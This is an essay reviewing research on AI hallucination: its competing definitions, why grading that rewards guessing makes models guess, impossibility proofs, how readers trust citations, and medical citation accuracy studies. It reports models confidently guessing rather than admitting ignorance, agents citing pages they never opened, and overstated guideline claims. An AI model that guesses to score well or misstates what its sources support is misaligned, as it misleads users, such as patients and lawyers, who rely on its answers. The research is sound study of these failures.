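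The models had only names to go on, even though this order looks sensible. They favoured invented agencies because the names sounded official, and Osmanovic Thunström was counting on the same effect when she invented a university. The government result may also partly reflect relevance, because Schuster and colleagues matched the agencies to the subject. The source for facts about people, for example, was a civil registry, which is the right place to look up a birth date. The test therefore can't separate trust in governments from trust in the office that keeps the record. A better test would have a tax office contradict a newspaper about a building's height.

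Models could switch to a less credible source's information when it appeared more than once, even though the repetition added no evidence. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Most models also rarely chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers offered that option. The three OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of about 1% or less, whether or not the tables had named sources. These models are older and smaller than the ones behind current products, which may do better, but developers shouldn't assume that a model will weigh sources correctly without help.

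### Does deference protect old mistakes?

Relying on authoritative sources leads to errors when the authorities are wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported in 1984 that many patients with ulcers carried a particular bacterium, but official advice did not widely recommend antibiotics until about ten years later. A chatbot that followed the textbooks in 1985 would have given the wrong cause and cited reputable sources for it. New articles based on its answers would have made the old view seem even better supported.

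Authority need not mean rank, which partly answers the objection. Marshall and Warren published their finding about ulcers in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, and a system that graded evidence could have reported it as new and still uncertain. Ignoring authority would be worse, because a system that counted mentions would still have favoured the textbook view, and one that favoured novelty would have accepted the invented disease bixonimania.

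Naming the source in the text helps here too. In 1985, "Stress and acid cause ulcers" was false, but adding "according to current textbooks" would have made it true and left room for doubt. Peng and Feng want systems to record when they generated an answer, what has changed since and why, so that users can revise their trust when the evidence changes.

The objection still applies to a system that discards everything below its cut-off, because its users never learn that anyone disagrees. Such a system should mention serious evidence against its answer, even when that answer follows the guideline. Some errors will still get through. In 1985, a patient would have received the wrong treatment whether they followed the best-sourced answer or asked almost any doctor.

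## What hallucination is and why it is treated as a central failure

"Hallucination" usually means a model's unfounded statements, but people who measure it count different things. For a summary, it makes sense to count text that the source doesn't support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, count plausible falsehoods, whether or not there is a source. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, count both kinds, so a statement can qualify because it lacks support, even if it is true, or because it is false, even if a source supports it.

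*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) defines hallucination for software that gives lawyers cited answers. An answer is hallucinated if it is false or if it cites a source that doesn't support it. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination even though the answer is true. "Yes" with no citation counts as incomplete rather than hallucinated, as does a refusal to answer.

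They put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand:

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 62% |

The tools are now out of date, but the table shows how much a hallucination rate depends on how answers are categorized. Ask Practical Law AI ties for the lowest rate largely because it often gave no usable answer. Of its answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, nearly half were hallucinated.

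LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The claim was defensible only in the sense that each link led to a real document. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

### Four rates from ten answers

Suppose a hospital gives a chatbot one leaflet about paracetamol, which contains a misprint, and asks it ten questions. Here is how the answers would count under each definition:

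| Answer | Number | Unsupported by the leaflet | False | Stanford definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the leaflet it cites supports it | 5 | No | No | No |
| True, but the leaflet it cites doesn't mention the point | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| True, with no citation, and the leaflet doesn't mention the point | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| False, because it repeats the misprint and cites the leaflet | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
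| False, and the leaflet it cites gives the right figure | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hallucination rate** | | **40%** | **20%** | **30%** |

Under the narrow definition LexisNexis needed, which counts only citations to nonexistent sources as hallucinations, the rate is zero because the leaflet exists. A developer who wanted a good headline could choose among four figures for the same output.

Hallucination rates also depend on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each Westlaw answer had more chances to contain an error. In 2025, OpenAI published both rates for its models with web browsing switched on. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

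### Two meanings of "extrinsic", and a disputed word

Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that isn't in the source. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and given a source that names Jane Austen. The answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination. "Jane Austen, who completed the manuscript in 1797" is extrinsic because the source doesn't include the date. Alansari and Luqman accept that extrinsic hallucinations can be true, and Austen did finish a first version of the novel in 1797.

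In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) uses "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Kalai and colleagues use it in much the same way. By their definition, the date of 1797 isn't a hallucination. Two studies that define the term differently could therefore find very different numbers of extrinsic hallucinations in the same summaries.

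Some people object to the word "hallucination". In psychology it means a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking, and a model that invents a court case hasn't misperceived anything. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, suggests that "imagination" might be a better name, because the same process also produces fiction and new ideas. Karpowicz keeps the usual term but notes that it isn't meant to trivialise the experience of people who have clinical hallucinations. Another candidate is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented details.

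A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, but "hallucination" suggests an occasional malfunction. "Guess" would often be more accurate. Even with a new word, people would still have to decide whether to count unsupported statements, false ones or both, and that decision matters far more than the word when comparing two products.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such answers in two stages.

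The first stage is the initial training on a large body of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's probabilities can double as a classifier that labels statements valid or invalid. Their result, leaving out some smaller terms, is

$$\text{rate of errors in generated text} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{rate of errors in classification}$$

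A model that can't tell a right birthday from a wrong one will generate wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared, much as a biologist who keeps catching species only once can infer that many more are uncaught. The result holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

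The second stage is the training that turns this base model into an assistant. Developers could use it to teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests they compete on discourage that. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

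Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > t$$

With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain.

Tests are probably not the only incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the human ratings that developers use in training, since raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how much a change in grading would reduce hallucination, so it's unclear how much each incentive contributes. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better under this kind of grading when a search finds nothing useful. Search also can't help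 much with a question such as how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Some researchers go further and claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. The best-known proof is by Xu and colleagues (2024), and Cossio explains how it works. Let *f* be a function that gives the one correct answer to every possible question, and let *h*ᵢ be the model after *i* training examples. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gets some question wrong:

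$$\forall i \;\; \exists s : \; h_i(s) \neq f(s)$$

The argument lists all possible questions and defines the correct answer to question *i* as something other than what *h*ᵢ, the model at stage *i*, would answer. The model is therefore wrong about at least one question at every stage. A variant of the argument makes it wrong about infinitely many.

The argument is valid but establishes little about chatbots. Its "truth" is a function built to contradict one particular model, with no connection to drug doses or court rulings. A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate, because the list of questions is infinite. Karpowicz reports that Suzuki and colleagues (2025) showed that the rate can become statistically negligible with enough good training data.

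The definition in the proof also allows only one correct output per question, so a model that answers "I don't know" to everything counts as hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues use a simple counterexample to show that hallucination in the ordinary sense is avoidable. A program that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. Their lower bound applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, which is typical of base models but not of finished assistants.

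Cossio concludes from the proof that external aids such as retrieval are necessary. They may be, but the proof doesn't show this, because the same construction works against any fixed program, including a chatbot with a search index.

Karpowicz's theorem is more limited. It treats a model as a set of components that compete to shape the answer, and lists four desirable properties of that process: truthful reports, no confidence beyond what the components supply, a contribution from every relevant component, and the best answer the available knowledge allows. When the components contest the same fact, no way of combining them can deliver all four. The theorem establishes excess confidence, and Karpowicz stresses that an overconfident answer may still be true. The paper's discussion of support is more useful for grounding. A program can check whether an answer stays within a given body of evidence,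 under conditions Karpowicz specifies, but no signal inside the model can guarantee that the answer is true.

None of these results rules out a system that is reliable on the questions its users ask and abstains on the rest.

### The argument from high stakes

Many failures of language models get less attention than hallucination. The case for treating it as central goes roughly as follows:

1. Supported and unsupported sentences look alike.
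2. Checking each one can cost as much as doing the work without the system.
3. In some settings, one error does serious harm.
4. People rely on the output without checking it.
5. So unsupported text undermines the use of the system in those settings, even when it is rare.

A single answer from a language model can be wrong without showing any sign of it. Alansari and Luqman note that older models' errors were easy to spot because the output was nonsense, while current models write fluently whether or not they are right. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible title and year, all of them wrong. A reader would have had no reason to doubt any one of these answers without seeing that the others disagreed with it.

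The software can sometimes detect the difference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. A product could display these estimates, but this may not help readers much. In an experiment described in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), people trusted the text less when coloured highlighting showed how confident the system was, whether the confidence was high or low.

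The second premise is too strong as a general claim. The trained raters in Hyderabad took 73 seconds to judge a short reply with the source in front of them. At that speed, checking twelve claims takes about 15 minutes. Writing a cited answer from scratch usually takes longer, because finding the right paragraph is harder than comparing a sentence with it.

Legal work is harder to check. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the Supreme Court had established a certain rule in *Robers v. U.S.*, when the court had held the opposite. The link worked, the case was real and the subject was right, so only someone who read the decision would have found the error. Magesh and colleagues also saw the tool repeat points from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the missing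 citations made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to trace.

The third premise is hardly in doubt. A New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In another error, Westlaw invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules stating that certain filing deadlines limit the court's power to hear a case. A lawyer who believed it might tell a client who had filed late to give up a case that could still have gone ahead. A wrong drug dose or a missed computer attack can do even more damage. But most of what people ask chatbots doesn't carry such risks, so the premise limits the argument to some uses.

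### How readers treat citations

The fourth premise is empirical, and several studies provide evidence on it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. For part of the group, the links were taken at random from other participants' questions.

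Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%), and hovering over a citation number to see the web address apparently counted as checking. Even the relevant links came from a web search run after ChatGPT had answered, so they didn't necessarily support the answer well.

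People who checked also trusted the answers less. Ding, Facciani and colleagues take this to mean that distrust leads people to check. That is plausible, but participants chose when to check, so some may have lost trust because of what they found.

Li and Aral ran a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants saw text from Google's AI summaries on nine topics, including gun control and how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links increased their trust in the text and their willingness to share it. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The random links in the smaller study did reduce trust somewhat, perhaps because their addresses were obviously off-topic, whereas an invented link can look exactly right.

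Both experiments measured what people reported about their trust. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* looks at behavior instead, using the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. Their 68,879 Google searches included 12,593 that produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when a summary was present and on 15% when there was none.

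Surveys give much higher figures. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. A year later, 42% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked the links to original sources, as Press Gazette reported. Reeves reported in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026) that just a quarter of ChatGPT users in a British survey for a publishers' association said they follow its links.

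The surveys probably overstate how much people check sources, though they don't quite measure the same thing as the browsing records. "Often" is vague, the people and products differ, and Pew matched clicks to only the first three links in each summary. But if a third of people clicked a link in just one summary in five, the overall rate would be about 7%, not the 1% Pew found.

Links seem to be a poor sign that an answer is accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave citations least often of all the models tested, in 84.7% of its responses, but was accurate 93.7% of the time.

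The model often hasn't opened the page either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had opened between 0.2% and 2.3% of the links in its research reports, depending on the test, and OpenAI's Sol between 16% and 30%. The agents worked mostly from the extracts shown in search results. An extract may well support the sentence that cites it, but it may also leave out a condition that appears further down the page, such as the weight limit on a dose.

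The fourth premise is therefore well supported for everyday searches. The argument depends on it also holding where errors have serious consequences, and the evidence for that is thinner. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, many people said they verify answers about health and politics elsewhere, though this is also self-reported. The lawyer in New York had strong professional reasons to check and didn't, but a single case doesn't establish what most lawyers do.

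### When rare errors are enough

The conclusion depends on how the premises combine. Suppose checking one claim takes *v* minutes, a share *e* of claims is wrong, and an error that slips through costs *h* minutes to put right. If readers can't tell which claims are doubtful, checking all of them is worthwhile when

$$e \times h > v$$

If a check takes 5 minutes and 1% of claims are wrong, checking every claim is worthwhile once a typical error does more harm than losing 500 minutes (about eight hours) of work. If only 0.1% are wrong, the threshold rises to about 83 hours. The harm from a lost lawsuit easily exceeds that, but the harm from a wrong date in a pub quiz doesn't. So the argument holds for uses where an error does great harm, even if errors are rare, but it doesn't show that hallucination makes chatbots useless in general. Even a lawyer who checks every claim may still save time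 compared with starting from scratch.

Error rates have fallen. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. AIgazine reports a rate of 0.8% for the later GPT-5.2, taken from another OpenAI document. That document gives GPT-5 with reasoning a rate of 1.1% rather than 4.5%, so OpenAI must have changed the test, and the improvement on the same test is from 1.1% to 0.8%. About one in 17 GPT-5.2 responses still contained a major error. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) did better than earlier Anthropic models on nearly every measure of honesty.

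Models from 2026 still often guess when they don't know the answer. When Claude Opus 4.8 failed to answer a question correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer 36% of the time instead of admitting ignorance. The rate was 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 86% for GPT-5.5. Reducing false statements also does not guarantee better citations. In the 2026 study mentioned earlier, about 11% of research agents' claims lacked sufficient support, a far higher rate than OpenAI's figures for false claims.

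Falling error rates can also make readers less careful. Suppose 5% of a system's claims are wrong and its users catch 90% of the errors. The errors they miss then make up 0.5% of all claims. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, but its users relax and catch only half of the errors, they still miss 0.5%. No study cited here has measured this effect over time, but the finding that people who distrust a system check it more suggests that it could happen.

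People make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare a system with whoever would otherwise do the work. Raters found that only 54% of the journalists' news summaries they judged passed the support test. Magesh and colleagues compared the legal tools with GPT-4 but not with lawyers, so their study can't show whether a junior lawyer would have done better than 65%. Junior lawyers still have advantages over the tools, because a supervisor can ask them which parts of a memo are shaky and they have careers to lose. One lawyer's mistake also reaches only a few clients, while a popular model may repeat the same mistake to thousands of people.

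The most serious objection is that omissions and bad judgement may do more harm than invented facts. A legal memo can cite ten real cases accurately and leave out the one that decides the matter. A reader who followed all ten links would find nothing wrong, and would have to redo the research to find the missing case. The second premise is true here, but the omission isn't hallucination under any of the definitions.

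Hallucination is best seen as a central failure of systems that people use for facts, though not necessarily the most harmful one. Treating it as the only failure would encourage developers to build systems that answer less, since that is the easiest way to avoid unsupported statements. The legal research tools Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both had a 17% hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave accurate answers less than a third as often.

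## Healthcare

Many people already act on what language models write about health, so medicine is a good place to study how much harm unsupported statements do. According to OpenAI figures cited in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Doctors use both general chatbots and specialised tools such as OpenEvidence. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* reports that the tool is free for qualified medical professionals and receives over a million queries a day. Models also draft replies to patients' messages and help researchers assess the trials that guidelines depend on.

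### How an error reaches a decision

A patient who asks a chatbot directly may have nobody to catch a mistake. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes a test in which chatbots left out emergency precautions for miscarriage and recommended giving infants water, which is unsafe. In a test by Draelos and colleagues, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

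Doctors can catch some errors in a model's output, depending on how they check it. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some American and Dutch doctors said they compared the output with their own knowledge or gut feeling. Others looked at the references, mainly to see whether the sources were reliable. A doctor using either method would miss a plausible statement linked to a respected guideline that doesn't contain it.

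When a model drafts a doctor's reply to a patient, the doctor has to catch the errors in a fluent text that is nearly ready to send. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 156 simulated messages to a cancer clinic. The drafts posed a risk of severe harm in 7.1% of cases and a risk of death in 0.6%, generally because they understated how urgent the situation was.

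Errors in research papers take longer to reach patients. A reviewer might copy an invented reference into a review, and a guideline panel might then rely on the review. The made-up disease bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed paper.

These studies graded the models' answers but did not follow patients. They show that models produce dangerous advice, but not how often people act on it and are harmed.

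### SourceCheckup

The best-known study of medical citations is by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their software, SourceCheckup, tested seven models on 800 questions and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. An earlier version of the paper, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, sets out the procedure:

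1. GPT-4 receives a medical web page and writes a question based on it. The pages came from the Mayo Clinic, from UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. The model under test writes a short answer and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. For example, a sentence that gives the rate of a disease in men and in women becomes two statements.
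4. The software downloads the text of each source.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source, so three statements and two sources make six comparisons. A statement counts as supported if at least one source supports it.

Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that none of the listed sources supported. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of the answers contained such a statement, and about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

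Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. In a sample that a doctor checked for the earlier version, 72 answers contained 330 statements, or about 4.6 each. If GPT-4o's answers were that long and each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, the share of fully supported answers would be

$$0.7^{4.6} \approx 0.19$$

The actual share was just over half, so a reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer has good reason to distrust the rest.

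The scoring generously lets any source on the list support any statement, even if the model attached the link to a different sentence. But it gives no credit for two pages that support a statement only when read together, as in the cycling example.

Three doctors also judged 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average. One passage in the earlier version suggests that the doctors were checking GPT-4's verdicts instead of judging the pairs independently, which would make agreement more likely. Even so, GPT-4 was probably about as good a judge as a single doctor.

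Search almost completely solved one problem, invented web addresses. In the earlier version, models without web access gave working addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while GPT-4 with search did not invent any.

### Newer models and exact quotes

Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Two urologists compared the answers with the European guidelines in force at each date.

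| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| Sources of high quality | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Sources that fully supported their claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |

The model's choice of sources improved much more than its use of them. The gain in accuracy comes from only four answers, so it could be due to chance. One error, giving radiotherapy a broader role than the guidelines do, appeared in both tests. These figures aren't comparable with SourceCheckup's, because Ekenci and Altan scored whole sources instead of statements. They also asked for references in a second message, after ChatGPT had answered, so the sources may not have shaped the answers.

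A link to a guideline of 100 pages is little help to a doctor with five minutes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, therefore tested whether models could attach an exact quote that proves each claim. They gave 14 models 222 questions, along with relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software checked that each quote appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a language model then judged whether the quotes supported the whole claim. Here are the results for six of the models:

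| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that their quotes fully support | Claims with full support, counting other text the model was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

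Most of the larger models copied text accurately but quoted too little of it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The quote included the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start. A doctor who sees only the quote can't tell whether the timing came from the guideline or from the model's memory.

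For the last column, a language model searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence and usually found it. As a result, the support rate for Claude Opus 5 is 37% when measured against the quotes and 85% when measured against the guideline text. The lower figure matters more here because the quotes were meant to save doctors from opening the guideline. But the instructions asked for short quotes, which partly explains the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked for quotes that covered every point, most models improved, though a gap remained.

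Models sometimes made a recommendation stronger than it was in the guideline, or extended advice for one group of patients to everyone. These errors are rarer than missing details but more worrying. Claude Opus 5 overstated the strength of a recommendation in 40 of its 645 claims with quotes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14 of 527. A longer quote would make the exaggeration easier to see, but it would not correct the claim.

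The test was also easier than ordinary use because Zhang and colleagues generated the questions from the guidelines, so they knew the guidelines contained the answers. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts, and their labels agreed closely with those verdicts (kappas of 0.81 and 0.86).

The makers of OpenEvidence promise doctors "point-of-care answers grounded in the latest research, complete with references", as Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) report in *OpenEvidence*. Its chief executive calls it a search engine because it provides sources for every query. But having a source doesn't make an answer reliable, since the aspirin example had one too. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* mentions an earlier Mayo Clinic study in which the tool performed comparably to physicians. That study covered five cases, far too few to estimate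 how often the tool's citations fail.

### References from memory

Studies that measure something else report much higher error rates. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested references on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as strokes and severe brain injuries. On 10 March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics, 300 in all. Two specialists looked up each reference without knowing which model had produced it.

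| Model | Any error | Major error or invented | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| All three | 55.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

The headline figure of 55.0% includes small errors, such as a misspelt name or a wrong page number, that wouldn't stop a reader from finding the paper. The 28.3% were references to papers that don't exist. Of those, 54% lacked an identifying number, compared with 26% of the others, so a missing number is a weak warning sign, and three of the invented references had a working number.

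Seifi and Seyfi switched search off and told the models to answer from training data only, so the study measures parametric memory and doesn't show how often a chatbot with search cites papers that don't exist. They used the ordinary web interface because most clinicians use it, but most clinicians have no reason to switch search off. They also asked for exactly ten references from 2020 or later and warned the models not to invent any. A model that could recall only seven had to break one of these instructions. The specialists checked whether each reference was real and accurate, but not whether it supported a medical claim.

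*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* illustrates how a model can avoid inventing references by leaving them out. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 always gave references, and the share that they invented ranged from 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Leaving out specific references makes an answer harder to check, but it is safer than giving convincing references to sources that don't exist.

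### Questions designed to mislead

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 found half of chatbots' health answers problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) in February 2025. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that an answer could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or to harm. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, and the average reference list scored 40% for completeness.

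ScienceAlert points out that the audit tested the free versions available in February 2025, so its results are older than its publication date suggests. The researchers also wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge, as do Peng and Feng, that this may have inflated the results. ScienceAlert replies that few people word their health questions carefully. That is true, but a carelessly worded question is different from one written to produce a bad answer, so the 50% is best read as a result from adversarial questions.

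Besides auditing for hallucination, the researchers paid particular attention to false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. A chatbot could do this even if every sentence had an accurate citation.

### Checking the answer before anyone reads it

If models sometimes drift from their sources, a second step could compare the answer with the sources and correct it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tried this with GPT-4o and a collection of medical guidelines. Like FactScore, their system checks an answer one small ("atomic") fact at a time, but it also corrects the errors it finds:

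1. It retrieves seven guideline passages and writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. It retrieves seven new passages for each fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the answer with the corrected facts.

Medical experts then compared the answers before and after the correction:

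| Questions | Wrong facts caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 80%, which seems to come from the first row. Vladika and colleagues used the questions in that row to choose their settings, so the other rows, where the system missed about half of the wrong facts, are better evidence.

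The real cases improved the most, probably because their first answers contained more errors. Twenty of the 40 answers improved and three got worse. The system also flagged some correct facts, and in the real cases its rewriting turned 17% of these into errors.

Every first answer already drew on retrieved guidelines, so these gains go beyond what grounding alone achieved. They are worth having when a mistake could affect someone's cancer treatment, but a doctor still needs to check the answers.

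Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, built a system that checks whether a source supports a model's answers but doesn't correct them. They applied it to a task from systematic reviews, which pool the trials on a medical question. Reviewers judge each trial's risk of bias by answering set questions about how the researchers ran it. Liang and colleagues had three models answer these questions, with explanations, from the reports of 97 trials. For each answer, a keyword search picked five short passages from the report, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported it.

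When the judgements were reduced to two categories, the models agreed with human reviewers 90% to 98% of the time, but the passages supported only 60% to 65% of the models' answers. A reviewer could therefore accept a correct verdict on a trial and find nothing in the report to justify the explanation.

The true rate of support is probably higher. A keyword search can miss the right passage, and some correct answers have no passage to quote. If a report omits how the researchers assigned patients to groups, a model can rightly answer that there is no information, but no sentence in the report will confirm it. GPT-3.5 also scored within about five percentage points of GPT-5, a much stronger model, which suggests that the method limits the scores more than the models do.

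### People misquote too

To judge these systems fairly, we need to compare them with human authors. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compare a statement with the title and abstract of the article it cites. They ran it on about 57,000 statements from 6,152 clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting their sources. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32. One of the 32 was a claim that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit.

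If about a third of all the flags are correct, roughly 1.5% of the guideline statements contradict the article they cite. The rate of misquotation must be higher, because this figure leaves out contradictions the model did not flag and statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Jin and colleagues also used their checker on answers to 40 medical questions by GPT-4o and GPT-5, which cited sources from memory. Across five common reference styles, 43% to 56% of the citations that matched a real article did not even partly support their claim. GPT-5 made several times as many claims as GPT-4o but did no better.

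Those rates are high, but 46% of the guideline citations would also fail under the same rule, since the checker found at least partial support for 54% of them. Jin and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 cites as well as a panel of experts. The models' figures exclude citations that matched no article, which made up 17% to 55% of the total depending on the style. The checker was also given only abstracts, so it could miss support for details that guideline authors often cite from the full text, though this probably inflates the models' failure rates as well. A proper comparison would have people and models write about the same questions and would check both against full articles.

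### When every fact is right

Ryan and colleagues invented a 23-year-old patient who thinks she may be pregnant and takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Three pharmacists judged 13 of the 16 claims in GPT-4o's answer to her true and the other three mostly true. However, the advice early in the answer was to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and the advice to stop immediately appeared only in the conclusion. The pharmacists wanted her to stop at once, without waiting for a test.

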